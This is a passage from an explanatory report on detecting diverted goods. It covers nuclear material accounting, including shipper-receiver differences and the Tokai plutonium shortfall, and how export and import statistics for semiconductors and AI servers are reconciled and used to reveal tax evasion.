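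When the software can't match the reports, IAEA analysts try to pair them by hand. If that fails, the agency asks the states. Every quarter it sends importing countries a list of shipments that other states say they have sent them, and every six months it tells states which of their transfers remain unconfirmed. The national authority then asks the facility concerned. The IAEA can follow up with more questions and an inspection. Gilligan and colleagues complain that some transfers stay open for months, years or even decades, and warn that they become harder to resolve with time. Some of the remedies they propose are simple, such as an email address for inquiries that still works after the official in charge has left.

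The share of foreign transfers that software could match seems to have changed little in 30 years. In 1985 it matched 5,416 of 20,670 records, or 26 percent, compared with about 25 percent in the 2016 study, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of transfer. No newer rate seems to be public. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) repeats the figures of 95 and 25 percent from a 2017 study without making a new count.

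Frazar and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built an experimental system that grades matches instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Two reports must first agree on the batch name, the element and the material balance areas. The program then gives the pair a score of 1 and subtracts penalties for differences in mass, date and number of items. Each penalty has its own weight and tolerance, and the initial tolerance for dates is 60 days. A pair with a low score counts as a partial match, and an inspector can see whether the score is low because the masses differ or only because the shipment was slow.

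Such a score would make a list of unmatched shipments more useful, since a difference in mass is more worrying than a late report. But the team tested its program only on simulated reports and left the renaming and regrouping of batches inside facilities for later work. The program also requires identical batch names, so it wouldn't remove the obstacle Nardi considered most important. Frazar and colleagues concede that the scoring doesn't require a blockchain, so ordinary software could do it.

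### How the two companies settle a difference

The shipper and the receiver can still disagree about how much uranium the cylinders contain after transit matching is complete. The NRC expects each plant to set a maximum time for each type of material for deciding whether a shipper-receiver difference (SRD) is significant. The plant's procedures should also state what counts as resolving an SRD.

The receiver first looks for typing errors, which can create large differences but can be corrected without handling the cylinder. In the earlier example, the factory measured a uranium-235 share of 4.495 percent and calculated an SRD of 115 grams. If a clerk typed 4.459 instead, the SRD would rise to 650 grams. This would exceed both the 500-gram minimum and the statistical limit, which is about 190 grams with standard errors of 0.1 percent on each side.

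If the entries are correct, staff review the data behind them. They repeat the basic calculations and check the measurement control data, which are the results of regular tests on standards with known values. A scale that read a test weight one kilogram too high in the week of the delivery would be a likely cause of the difference.

Only then does the factory measure the material again, preferably with a new sample and a different scale, so that it doesn't repeat the original error. If the new measurement doesn't resolve the difference, the receiver notifies the shipper and asks it to do a similar investigation.

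When neither company can explain the difference, they turn to a referee laboratory and agree on how to take the samples. Unless their contract provides otherwise, both companies then book whichever of their two values is closer to the referee's. But if the referee's value lies between the two and outside the statistical limits of both, they book the referee's value.

Suppose the shipper reports 67,000 grams of uranium-235 and the receiver reports 66,400. Each measurement has a standard error of 0.1 percent, so limits of two standard errors lie about 134 grams above and below the reported value.

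| Referee's value | Position | Value both companies book |
|---|---|---|
| 66,480 g | Within the receiver's limits | 66,400 g (receiver's) |
| 66,720 g | Between the two, outside both sets of limits | 66,720 g (referee's) |
| 66,950 g | Within the shipper's limits | 67,000 g (shipper's) |
| 66,200 g | Below both values | 66,400 g (receiver's) |

In the last case, the referee finds less uranium than either company, but its result still isn't entered in the books. The referee mainly decides which company measured better, and the rule rewards that company by adopting its value. This probably encourages careful measurement more than averaging the two values would, because a company can't count on raising the recorded value by overstating its own figure.

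A referee laboratory can settle which value to record without explaining why the values differed. Suppose a thief took 20 kg of UF6 from the cylinder in transit. The remaining material would have the same composition, so all three laboratories would agree on the percentages, and only the weights would differ. The factory would have found this discrepancy on the first day if it weighed the cylinder on arrival, but if it waited, the loss could also have happened in its own storeroom.

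Investigations can also change accounts beyond the disputed shipment. Suppose investigators find that the factory's scale read half a kilogram too low for the last 40 cylinders, all containing uranium enriched to 4.5 percent. Each error is about 15 grams of uranium-235, too little to attract attention, but the total is about 600 grams. The NRC expects the plant to add up such biases and correct its inventory difference, the American term for material unaccounted for (MUF). If the plant has already closed its books for the period, it records the correction as a prior period adjustment.

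The NRC lists theft in transit as a possible cause of an SRD, but its guide contains no example of a theft discovered through one. According to the American Nuclear Society, more than half of the material thefts that states have reported to the IAEA took place during transport. That count includes radioactive sources from industrial and medical devices, which nuclear material accounts don't cover, so it can't show how well receipt checks detect stolen uranium or plutonium.

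### The missing plutonium at Tokai

On 28 January 2003, the Japanese government disclosed a shortage of 206 kg of plutonium at the Tokai reprocessing plant. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, so the shortage was enough, in theory, for about 25 nuclear weapons. The Japan Times reported that the science ministry denied that anyone could have illicitly removed plutonium from the plant.

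A reprocessing plant cuts up spent fuel from power reactors and dissolves it in acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. The 206 kg shortage was a cumulative SRD that built up between the start of operations in 1977 and the end of September 2002. By then the plant had processed 1,003 tonnes of spent fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, according to The Japan Times. The shortage was about 3 percent of the plutonium extracted. It had grown by an average of about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, a year.

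Fresh fuel for these reactors contains uranium, and plutonium forms inside the sealed rods while the reactor runs. When a power station ships spent fuel to Tokai, it states a quantity of plutonium calculated with a computer model of the reactor. The plant makes the first direct measurement after it has chopped up and dissolved the fuel, filtered the solution and collected it in the input accountability tank. *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), the science ministry's report on improved accounting at the plant, defines the SRD as the power station's estimate minus the quantity measured in this tank.

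A difference could therefore arise in three ways. The reactor calculation could be wrong, plutonium could disappear or leave the process before it reached the tank, or the measurement in the tank could be wrong. The Japanese government, the plant's operator and the IAEA formed a working group to investigate. On 1 April 2003, the ministry published the results:

| Cause | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Filter washings that went straight to the waste tanks | 106 kg |
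| Radioactive decay before the plant measured the fuel | 29 kg |
| Plutonium left on pieces of fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| Remaining difference | 59 kg |
| Total | 206 kg |

The largest item was plutonium that had never left the site. After dissolving the fuel, the plant passed the solution through a filter to remove solid residue. When operators washed the filter, some of the residue and the plutonium in it flowed into the high-level liquid waste tanks. This route bypassed the accountability tank, so the receiver's figure did not include this plutonium.

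Using better methods of analysis, the operator eventually determined that the waste tanks held 94 kg of plutonium. A new assessment put another 17 kg in waste that had already gone to the plant's vitrification facility, which turns liquid waste into glass. After rounding, the total was 110 kg. About 4 kg of this had entered the waste after passing through the accountability tank, where the plant had already measured it as received. That left 106 kg to explain the SRD.

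The 29 kg of plutonium had decayed into americium. The isotope that decays this way, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14 years. If it makes up 12 percent of the plutonium in a batch of spent fuel, a year of storage removes about 0.6 percent of the total, or nearly 6 kg per tonne of plutonium. The shipper's figure applied to the day the fuel left the power station, but Tokai often measured the plutonium much later. The accounts had excluded such decay from the SRD from 1994 onward. The 29 kg was the decay from earlier years, which nobody had evaluated before.

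The 12 kg of plutonium had stuck to the hulls, the short pieces of metal tube left after the fuel inside dissolves. The plant discards the hulls as solid waste and had underestimated how much plutonium they carried. The operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States developed a monitor that detects the neutrons from this plutonium, and used it to revise the estimate.

These causes account for 147 kg. The ministry names errors in the reactor calculation as another main cause but doesn't say how many kilograms they explain. They are therefore part of the 59 kg left after the working group subtracted everything it could quantify. The ministry judges this remainder, about 0.9 percent of the plutonium the plant had processed, to be reasonable given the errors in the calculations and measurements involved. The Japan Times reported in April that the ministry blamed "a computational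 error" for the discrepancy, but that explanation fits the remaining 59 kg much better than the original 206 kg.

The explanation for the 59 kg is plausible, because a reactor model that consistently predicts slightly too much plutonium adds to the total with every delivery. A bias of 0.9 percent would be enough to account for it. The 59 kg would pass the test of twice the combined standard error if the standard error of the whole sum were about 30 kg, or 0.43 percent.

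But accounts with an error of that size can't rule out a loss of 8 kg over the same period. The remaining difference averages about 2.4 kg a year, and the figures alone can't show whether it comes from a steady error in the model or a steady removal of plutonium before the accountability tank. The plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) wouldn't show this either, because plutonium that never reached the tank didn't enter the measured inventory.

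The case against diversion therefore depends mainly on other safeguards. The ministry cites containment and surveillance, IAEA inspections, checks of the plant's design and visits intended to detect undeclared activities. It writes that on that basis the IAEA also saw no reason to fear diversion. The IAEA confirmed the revised figures as well. This makes the account more credible than a statement from the operator alone, but all three members of the working group already had some responsibility for the plant's accounts or for checking them.

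The evidence for the 147 kg is stronger, because most of it concerns material the operator could still analyze. If the 106 kg had left the site, the waste tanks and the glass would not have contained it. The ministry acknowledged that the corrections had taken too long and said it would apply the lessons at Rokkasho, Japan's newer reprocessing plant.

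## Why export and import figures for semiconductors disagree

At Tokai, investigators could divide most of the 206 kg among several causes because much of the plutonium was still on the site. Statisticians comparing two countries' chip figures usually no longer have the chips to measure, but they know the common innocent causes of a mirror gap and can often say in which direction each one shifts it.

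Large gaps are common in ordinary trade. *Bilateral trade asymmetries* (2021), a World Statistics Congress paper, compares export and import figures for trade among 15 Asia-Pacific economies, which form 210 exporter-importer pairs. The two figures differed by more than 20 percent in 99 pairs in 2010 and in 78 pairs, still more than a third, in 2019.

### Freight and insurance

As with the server sold to Malaysia, freight and insurance make the mirror gap negative. The size of the effect varies by goods and route. *Assessing China's Merchandise Trade Data Using Mirror Statistics* (Day, 2015) assumes that freight and insurance make up 5 percent of the value of China's imports, and notes an older International Monetary Fund estimate of 10 percent. *Methodology of U.S.-China-Hong Kong Triangular Merchandise Trade Statistic Reconciliation* (Hammer, Jones and Wang, 2013) uses American freight data,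 and its deductions for 2011 come to about 2.4 percent of China's reported imports from the United States and 1.5 percent of Hong Kong's. Chips are light for their price, so freight and insurance are probably a share of their value at the low end of these figures, even when they travel by air.

The United States also publishes its imports at a value that excludes freight and insurance. Deducting 5 percent for freight from those figures before comparing them with another country's exports would create an artificial positive gap.

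Exchange rates can add a gap in either direction, because two statistical offices may convert the same invoice at rates from different dates.

### Country of origin and last known destination

Under United Nations guidelines, exporting countries should record the last known destination of the goods, and importing countries should record the country of origin. The entries match for a direct sale, but not when a third country made the goods.

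The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compiles economic statistics, used semiconductors to illustrate this in January 2026. In 2024, the United States recorded about $10.2 billion more in semiconductor exports to Mexico than Mexico recorded in semiconductor imports from the United States. Companies had imported chips into the United States from elsewhere and then re-exported them to Mexico. American officials correctly recorded these as exports to Mexico, and Mexican officials correctly recorded them as imports from the countries that had made the chips. Freight can't explain any of the gap, because it raises the value of imports relative to exports.

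Mexico's statistics record the chips as imports from the countries that produced them, so these imports exceed the exports to Mexico that those countries report. A positive gap with a hub and negative gaps of similar size with producers are a typical sign of trade through a third country.

UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, lists the two rules among the three main reasons for mismatched figures. According to the guidelines, recording imports by origin prevents the two countries from recording a transaction symmetrically. Importers may therefore also record the country of consignment, which is roughly the country that dispatched the goods. With that entry, Mexico's figures would show how many of its Taiwanese chips came through the United States.

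How carefully officials apply the origin rule can greatly affect the figures. Fung (1998), in *Accounting for Chinese Trade*, reports that Hong Kong was the largest supplier in China's import statistics from 1987 to 1992. In 1993 the Chinese authorities began to trace origins more seriously, and Hong Kong fell to fourth place, behind Japan, the United States and Taiwan.

For AI hardware, the origin itself can be uncertain. In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ruled on a rack of AI servers, the GB300 NVL72, in *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026). The rack holds 18 trays made in Taiwan, each with four graphics processing units (GPUs). A factory in Mexico installs the trays, adds cooling, power and networking, and ships the rack to the United States. CBP decided that this work does not turn the trays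 into a new product, so the rack counts as Taiwanese for certain American duties. Under the North American trade agreement, however, CBP treated it as a regional product. If U.S. import statistics list Taiwan as the origin, Mexico will record an export to the United States that the United States records as an import from Taiwan.

### Hubs and mark-ups

The origin rule matters most for places that trade goods they don't make. According to the OECD, re-exports make up roughly 90 percent of Hong Kong's exports. In 2024 most of these goods came from mainland China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and they went mainly to mainland China, the United States, Vietnam and India. They were mainly electrical machinery, telecommunications equipment and computers, the categories that include chips and servers.

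The trader in the hub adds a mark-up. If a Taiwanese company sells a board for $100 to a trader in Hong Kong, who sells it to an Indian buyer for $115, India records an import from Taiwan worth $115 plus freight. Taiwan's figure would have been $100 even if it had known the final destination and recorded an export to India. The mark-up therefore makes the gap between producer and final buyer negative.

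Fung reports a 1988 survey of Hong Kong traders that found mark-ups of 16 percent on Chinese goods and 14 percent on goods from elsewhere. An official survey for 1990 found 13.4 percent on all re-exports. Hong Kong's statistics department gave a re-export margin of 17.9 percent for 2003 in *Offshore trade earnings up 13.1% in 2003* (2005). Hammer and colleagues cite an estimate of around 10 percent for American goods on their way to China. These figures are old and cover all kinds of goods, so they give only a rough idea of the margin on a processor today.

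Transshipment causes a similar mismatch but leaves even less evidence. Trade statistics cover goods that add to or subtract from a country's stock of material resources, according to UN Comtrade's *Concepts and definitions of International Merchandise Trade Statistics*. Singapore's statistics therefore exclude a container that only changes ships there. If China records the container as an export to Singapore, Singapore has no matching import and the gap is positive. The country that finally receives the container records an import from China, which creates a negative gap between China and that country. Day suspects that re-exports or transshipment explain why China's reported exports to Singapore had far exceeded Singapore's reported imports from China since 2005.

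Two importing countries can also both count the same goods. Day suggests that some Chinese goods reach Canada through the United States, and that both countries record them as imports from China. China exported them only once, so its export total is lower than the total imports its partners report.

Hubs could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing the origin and destination of their re-exports. But the OECD found that only about 30 percent of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports, and around 20 percent also report the origin.

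### Free zones, timing and confidential figures

Countries count imports at different points. Under the general trade system, a country counts goods when they enter its territory, including its free zones and customs warehouses. Under the special system, it counts them only when they leave the zone or warehouse for the domestic market. If the importing country uses the special system, goods in a zone create a positive gap that lasts until they enter the domestic market, or becomes permanent if the owner sends them on to another country.

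*Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), a decision of the U.S. Court of International Trade, concerns four shipments of Nvidia boards that a cryptocurrency mining company brought from China into an American foreign trade zone in late 2021 and only later entered for domestic use. American statistics offer one count of goods on arrival, including arrival in a zone, and another of goods on entry for domestic use, so an analyst has to choose the one that matches the exporter's. Zones can also cause negative gaps because, as UN Comtrade notes, the exporting country may not record goods that pass through its industrial processing zones.

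Timing depends on the length of the journey and on whether trade is growing. If goods take d days to arrive and leave at an even rate, the monthly gap is about

gap = (d / 30) × (this month's exports − last month's exports)

If monthly exports rise from $900 million to $1 billion and shipping takes three days, the gap is about $10 million, or 1 percent of the month's exports. If shipping takes 30 days by sea, the gap is $100 million. The gap is positive when trade grows and negative when it shrinks. Day added the monthly figures into quarters to reduce this effect. But large orders don't leave at an even rate, and goods can stay in a customs warehouse for months, so some timing differences remain even in annual figures.

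Finally, a statistical office may withhold a figure that would reveal one company's business and publish the trade under an unspecified product or partner instead. This can easily happen with semiconductors, because few companies make a given type of chip. The gap is negative if the exporting country withholds the figure and positive if the importing country does, and it can be as large as the whole trade.

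### One accelerator, several codes

The HS code of an accelerator depends on what surrounds the chip. American decisions and code lists give these results:

| Form | Six-digit code | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bare GPU | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers |
| GPU on a circuit board | 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers |
| Motherboard with a combined central and graphics processor | 8471.50 | Processing units of computers |
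| Rack with 72 GPUs | 8471.50 | Processing units of computers |

The second row comes from the Atlas Power case. Each board has an Nvidia GPU and memory but no central processor, so it works only when connected to a computer. Customs accepted code 8473.30 when the boards arrived, and kept it when Atlas protested against a 25 percent duty. After Atlas sued, the government's lawyers argued for a different code, 8543.90, which covers parts of other electrical machines. The U.S. Court of International Trade chose 8473.30 in January 2026, more than four years after the import. Since the U.S. government took both positions on the same board, an exporting and an importing country could easily record it under different codes without either being careless.

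CBP also chose 8473.30 for an external graphics unit in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025), but it chose 8471.50 for a motherboard in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026). The person filling in the form may see little difference between these products, since each is or contains a circuit board with a powerful processor. Wove, a company that sells tariff data, lists an Nvidia A100 accelerator under 8471.50 in *NVIDIA A100 Tensor Core GPU from Mexico*, although the court put a board with a closely related chip under 8473.30. The listing isn't an official ruling, but an importer might rely on it.

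When the exporting and importing countries record the same goods under different codes, the two codes show gaps of equal size and opposite sign. If the exporting country records $50 million of boards under 8471.50 and the importing country records them under 8473.30, the gap is plus $50 million for the first code and minus $50 million for the second. Adding the codes together removes both gaps, but the combined figure also includes ordinary desktop processors, office computers and spare parts.

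More detailed national codes help only partly. Schedule B, the American list of export codes, has a separate line for graphics processing units (GPUs), reproduced in Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*. Officials record both their number and value. The American import tariff also separates GPUs from central processors and signal processors. These lines include gaming chips but exclude GPUs already on boards or in servers, which is how most accelerators are shipped. Other countries don't have to use the same subdivisions, and the shared six-digit code covers every kind of processor.

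A newer American tariff heading, 9903.79.01, covers certain "semiconductor articles" at 25 percent, according to Wove. Importers report such headings in addition to the ordinary code. The heading could in principle identify some shipments more precisely, but an exporting country would have no matching entry.

The same code can also cover products with very different numbers of GPUs. According to the ruling on the GB300 rack, a tray with four GPUs enters Mexico under 8471.50, and the finished rack with 72 enters the United States under the same code. Unit counts therefore don't reliably indicate the number of accelerators traded. World trade totals for this code also count the trays twice, first on their own and then as part of the rack.

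### A gap without an error

Suppose a distributor in Singapore buys 100 servers from a company in Taiwan for $300,000 each. Freight and insurance cost another $6,000 per server. The distributor keeps 40 of the servers for customers in Singapore and sells the other 60 to a company in Malaysia for $330,000 each, with transport costing $2,000 per server. All three countries follow the guidelines. In millions of dollars, they record:

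| Flow | Exporter's figure | Importer's figure | Mirror gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Singapore | 30.00 | 30.60 | −0.60 |
| Singapore to Malaysia | 19.80 | 0 | +19.80 |
| Taiwan to Malaysia | 0 | 19.92 | −19.92 |

The figures disagree even though nobody made a mistake and no servers were lost. Taiwan recorded no exports to Malaysia because Singapore was the only destination it knew of. Malaysia recorded no imports from Singapore because the servers originally came from Taiwan. The three gaps add up to minus $0.72 million, exactly the cost of transport and insurance.

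To correct the figures, an analyst first removes the freight from both import figures. The second step is to reassign Singapore's re-exports to Taiwan, so that they become Taiwanese exports to Malaysia. This removes all the gaps, but 60 servers now count twice, once on their way to Singapore and once on their way to Malaysia. The last step is to take those 60 out of the flow to Singapore. In each cell below, the exporter's figure comes first:

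| Flow | Freight removed | Re-exports reassigned | Double counting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Singapore | 30.00 / 30.00 | 30.00 / 30.00 | 12.00 / 12.00 |
| Singapore to Malaysia | 19.80 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Taiwan to Malaysia | 0 / 19.80 | 19.80 / 19.80 | 19.80 / 19.80 |

The analyst has to know the mark-up for the last step. The 60 servers cost $18.0 million when they left Taiwan. Subtracting their resale value of $19.8 million instead of that cost would leave $10.2 million for Singapore, equal to 34 servers rather than 40. Even the correct calculation credits Taiwan with $1.8 million that the distributor in Singapore earned. Fung makes the same objection to figures for trade through Hong Kong, because the value added there belongs to Hong Kong.

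The second step requires figures for Singapore's re-exports by both origin and destination. Day could get such figures for Hong Kong but not for Singapore, so left part of the Singapore gap uncorrected.

### The triangular method

Hammer, Jones and Wang, economists at the U.S. International Trade Commission, use Hong Kong's detailed figures to reconcile American and Chinese statistics. They treat China and Hong Kong as one trading partner.

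For goods going to the United States, they add up American imports from China and Hong Kong. They then subtract imports into Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands, which American statistics include but Chinese and Hong Kong statistics treat as separate territories. The other side of the comparison is the sum of China's exports to the United States, Hong Kong's exports of its own products, and Hong Kong's re-exports of Chinese goods. Freight needs no correction, because the American figures exclude it. For 2011, in billions of dollars:

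| American figures | | Chinese and Hong Kong figures | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports from China | 399.3 | China's exports to the United States | 324.5 |
| Imports from Hong Kong | 4.3 | Hong Kong's own exports | 0.9 |
| Less Puerto Rico and Virgin Islands | −0.9 | Hong Kong's re-exports of Chinese goods | 37.1 |
| Total (rounded) | 402.8 | Total (rounded) | 362.4 |

A direct comparison between China and the United States gives a gap of minus $74.9 billion. The triangular method explains a little less than half of this gap, reducing it to minus $40.4 billion.

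In the other direction, American goods that pass through Hong Kong to China appear in both Hong Kong's and China's imports from the United States. Hammer and colleagues subtract them once. They also remove American goods that Hong Kong re-exports to third countries, and deduct freight from the Chinese and Hong Kong import values. This works much better, leaving a gap for 2011 of plus $2.0 billion, about 1.5 percent of the trade, compared with a direct gap of minus $18.3 billion.

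That small remainder is misleading for anyone interested in chips, because gaps in different products cancel in the total. The Chinese and Hong Kong import figures still exceeded the American export figures by 10.4 percent of the imports for electrical machinery, which includes chips, and by 11.9 percent for machinery, which includes computers. Other products, such as precious metals, had gaps in the opposite direction.

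To find out where the gap in goods going to the United States came from, the team split it by route. This version excludes some special tariff chapters and tries to avoid counting goods twice, so its total is slightly different. The figures for 2011 are again in billions of dollars:

| Route | American imports | Chinese and Hong Kong exports | Mirror gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Chinese ports | 326.3 | 299.9 | −26.3 |
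| Through third countries | 18.1 | 0.4 | −17.7 |
| All trade involving Hong Kong | 53.8 | 53.2 | −0.6 |

Trade through hubs other than Hong Kong seems to have the same origin problem. China recorded $0.4 billion of exports that it knew would reach the United States through these hubs, while American officials traced $18.1 billion back to China. The method doesn't correct for this trade because it uses only Hong Kong's re-export figures.

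The gap in direct trade is harder to explain, since the goods went straight from a Chinese port to the United States. One possible innocent explanation is that a trading company elsewhere buys the goods in China and invoices the American importer at a higher price while the ship is at sea. False invoicing could also cause the gap. *China's Global Trade Balance Discrepancy* (Liu, Kemper and colleagues, 2008) also concluded that Hong Kong could not account for most of the mismatch in China's figures. Trade through Hong Kong made up only 18 percent of China's trade with 41 partners in 2007.

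The nearly perfect agreement for Hong Kong is also less impressive than it looks. Hong Kong's trade statistics exclude transshipment, so the team had to estimate it. For each six-digit code, they compared the quantity China reported sending to the United States through Hong Kong with the quantity Hong Kong reported re-exporting. Whenever China's figure was larger, they counted the difference as transshipment. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary trade, but the method would also classify goods that disappeared in Hong Kong as transshipped.

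The team estimated $15.3 billion of transshipment through Hong Kong in 2011, but American shipping records contain only $10.8 billion. The $4.5 billion difference may well be an error in the estimate, but it is hard to see in the total, which is small because this excess nearly offsets gaps of $5.1 billion in the opposite direction in Hong Kong's own exports and re-exports.

Comparing advanced technology products takes another step because the two governments define them differently. The American list for 2012 had 612 products, each with a ten-digit code. China's 2006 export catalogue had 1,601. The two countries' codes match only to six digits, so the team couldn't look up the American products directly in Chinese data.

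Instead, they used American figures to calculate advanced products' share of the trade under each six-digit code, and applied that share to the Chinese and Hong Kong figures. If advanced products made up 40 percent of American imports from China under one code, 40 percent of China's exports to the United States under that code would count as advanced. The rest of the calculation is the same as before.

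This makes the totals comparable, but the Chinese figure for advanced products then depends on the American one. Suppose the real share of advanced products in China's exports was 50 percent and a fifth of them never reached the United States. The method would show only any remaining difference in the total for the code, not the change in composition. An analyst who estimated accelerators as a fixed share of code 8471.50 would have the same problem.

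### The OECD's balanced dataset

The triangular method needs one well-documented hub. The OECD attempts a similar correction in its Balanced International Merchandise Trade Statistics (BIMTS), which cover about 200 economies and more than 5,500 products from 1995 to 2024.

Cassimon, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *The OECD Balanced International Merchandise Trade Dataset (BIMTS)*. The OECD collects the figures, fills gaps in them and converts them all to the same edition of the HS codes. It then corrects apparent misclassifications and assigns confidential trade to the most likely product and partner. Finally, it removes freight and insurance from the import values, then reassigns re-exports to the countries that produced the goods.

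How well the last adjustment works depends on what the hub reports. If the hub publishes the value, origin and destination of its re-exports, the OECD can reassign them much as in the Singapore example. If the origin is missing, the OECD infers the most likely one from other trade flows. If the hub reports no re-exports, the OECD looks for what it calls "symmetric asymmetries", a gap with the hub and an opposite gap with a producer, and uses them to estimate the value and origin of the re-exports.

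Re-exports identified in these ways totaled about $905 billion in 2024, or 4.0 percent of world exports, up from 1.5 percent in 1995. Part of this growth may reflect better reporting, since the OECD notes that it can identify more re-exports as more data become available.

These corrections reduce the gaps but don't eliminate them, so the OECD replaces the two remaining figures with a weighted average, as its *Balanced trade statistics* explains. The weights come from a symmetry index, which measures how well a country's figures generally agree with those of its partners, and the country with the better record gets more weight.

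BIMTS has two versions of the balanced figure. The first includes re-exports, so in the Singapore example it would contain $30.0 million from Taiwan to Singapore and $19.8 million from Taiwan to Malaysia, counting 60 servers twice. The second removes the re-exported servers from the flow to the hub. The OECD argues that this version represents trade between the United States and Mexico better than either country's raw figures do.

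Balancing is probably right for a study of supply chains, but an investigator may be looking for the difference it removes. Suppose five of the 60 servers in the Singapore example went elsewhere, though the Singapore papers listed Malaysia as their destination. Malaysia would then record 55 servers, worth $18.15 million without freight. After the correction for re-exports, a gap of $1.65 million would remain, the value of the five missing servers. Balancing with equal weights would remove this gap by replacing $19.80 million and $18.15 million with their average, $18.98 million. That equals 57.5 servers, a number neither country recorded.

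Some of the information can disappear even earlier. When a hub doesn't report its re-exports, the OECD uses the gaps as evidence of innocent trade through a third country. When it corrects misclassifications, it may move trade from one product code to another because that makes the figures agree. Both adjustments are sensible for estimating who trades what with whom, but in making them the OECD assumes that the missing goods are somewhere in the statistics.

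The OECD presents BIMTS as an addition to national figures rather than a replacement. In its overview of balanced trade data, it writes that it is better to improve statistics at their source than to balance them mechanically. Anyone looking for diverted goods would need the export and import figures after the freight and re-export corrections but before the averaging, and a record of which re-exports the hub reported and which the OECD inferred.

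Newer research tries to preserve the unexplained part instead. *A Disaggregated Analysis of Unexplained Trade for the United States* (Phillips and Ahmad, 2026) uses a gravity model, which predicts trade from factors such as the size of two economies and the distance between them. It looks for trade that the model doesn't explain, product by product, partly to identify illegal transshipment. Unexplained trade can also mean that the model predicted badly, which is quite likely for a product whose trade depends on a few factories and a few very large orders.

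## When trade gaps have revealed evasion and when they have misled

After statisticians correct for freight and re-exports, part of a mirror gap usually remains. The size of this remainder doesn't show whether traders lied or officials recorded the same goods differently. Economists have made more progress on the narrower question of whether gaps across many products are larger where traders had more to gain from lying.

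### Missing imports from Hong Kong

In the late 1990s, a Chinese importer who understated the value of a shipment saved both tariff and value-added tax (VAT), which together averaged 36 percent. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, looked for this kind of cheating by comparing Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong in 1998. They took the Hong Kong figure as the true one and measured how far the Chinese figure fell short of it:

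gap = log(Hong Kong's exports) − log(China's imports)

The logarithms turn the difference into an approximate percentage, so products with large and small trade are comparable. For each of 1,663 products with six-digit codes, Fisman and Wei then related the gap to the Chinese tax rate:

gap = α + β × tax rate + error

Anything that affects all products alike, such as a uniform freight charge, goes into the constant α. Causes that differ between products but are unrelated to the tax rate go into the error term. Only causes that grow with the tax rate affect β, which is estimated at 2.93, so each additional percentage point of tax widens the gap by about 3 percent.

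Suppose Hong Kong reports exporting $100 million each of two products to China, and China reports importing $100 million of the first. If the tax on the second is 10 percentage points higher, the estimate implies that China would report importing only about $75 million of it.

The average gap in these data was negative, so the average alone would have suggested that nothing was missing. Hong Kong re-exported more than five times as much to China as it exported of its own goods, and Chinese customs seem to have counted some of the re-exports as Hong Kong products, which inflated China's figure for imports from Hong Kong. But a product's tax rate was the same whether it came from Hong Kong or only through it, so importers had no tax reason to misstate its origin. The confusion should therefore have been no greater for heavily taxed products, and it left β largely unaffected.

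Fisman and Wei also found that the gap for a heavily taxed product was larger when similar products carried lower taxes, which suggests that importers evaded tax by declaring it as one of those products. In 1996, for example, the gap for the most heavily taxed types of furniture was 64 percent higher than for the most lightly taxed types in the same four-digit group. After China introduced uniform rates for furniture in 1997, the difference shrank to about 3 percent.

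The quantities support this reading, because once the analysis allowed for false labels, there was no sign that importers had understated the total number of goods. Customs counted the goods but recorded them under the wrong code or at too low a price.

Two further checks make a coincidence less likely. Many imports were exempt from tariffs, and the tax rate made no difference to the gap for fully exempt products. Taxes fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points between 1997 and 1998, and the gap shrank more for products with larger cuts. This second result is noisier, partly because the main reform took effect in October 1997 and importers may have delayed shipments until then.

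Comparing trade gaps with tax rates can reveal evasion across a large group of products, but a customs officer can't tell from a large gap in one product whether it came from evasion. Even when Fisman and Wei averaged the gaps for all products with the same tax rate, the rate explained only about a quarter of the variation.

### Two taxes that move the gap in opposite directions

Taxes may also explain part of the gap that Hammer, Jones and Wang found in direct trade from China to the United States. The American import figure was larger than the Chinese export figure, and importers evading American tariffs would report less, so tariff evasion can't be the main cause.

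Ferrantino, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Avoidance Behaviors of Exporters and Importers*, looked at the Chinese border. Most countries refund the whole VAT on exports, but China often refunded only part of it. The exporter lost the unrefunded part, called net VAT, on every dollar it declared, so it gained by declaring less.

Their model treats lying as a calculation. In a simplified form, a trader hides a share δ of a shipment's value from a tax at rate t. The saving is tδ per dollar of goods. The expected penalty is (a/2)δ², where a measures how strict enforcement is, so a large lie costs disproportionately more than a small one. The trader does best at

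δ = t / a

The same goods cross two borders, each with its own tax and enforcement, and traders can report a different value at each. Doubling the tax doubles the understatement, and doubling the strictness of enforcement halves it.

Using six-digit data for 2002 to 2008, Ferrantino and colleagues estimated both effects:

| | Chinese net VAT | American tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 4% | 3% |
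| Understatement for each percentage point | 3.73% | 1.79% |
| Implied understatement | 14.9% of Chinese exports | 5.4% of American imports |
| Larger figure as a result | American | Chinese |

The two kinds of cheating partly offset each other in the trade gap. Together they make the American figure about 9.5 percent larger than the Chinese one, compared with a typical difference of 21 percent in the data. If they had offset each other fully, there would have been no gap despite fraud at both borders.

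The VAT result held up in several versions of the analysis. The effect was much weaker for processing exports, which factories make from imported parts. Chinese customs supervise this trade more closely, and exporters have less to gain under the tax rules from understating it. For domestic firms, each point of net VAT widened the discrepancy by about 4.1 percent for ordinary exports but only about 1 percent for processing exports.

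The evidence on tariffs is weaker. When the team removed extreme values and compared each product only with itself over time, the tariff effect was no longer statistically significant. They also suspected that traders misstated values to move money past China's capital controls. This incentive changes from year to year but is much the same for every product, so they could only show that the discrepancy narrowed in years when money was probably flowing into China. They also tried including corporate income taxes but left them out after getting poor results.

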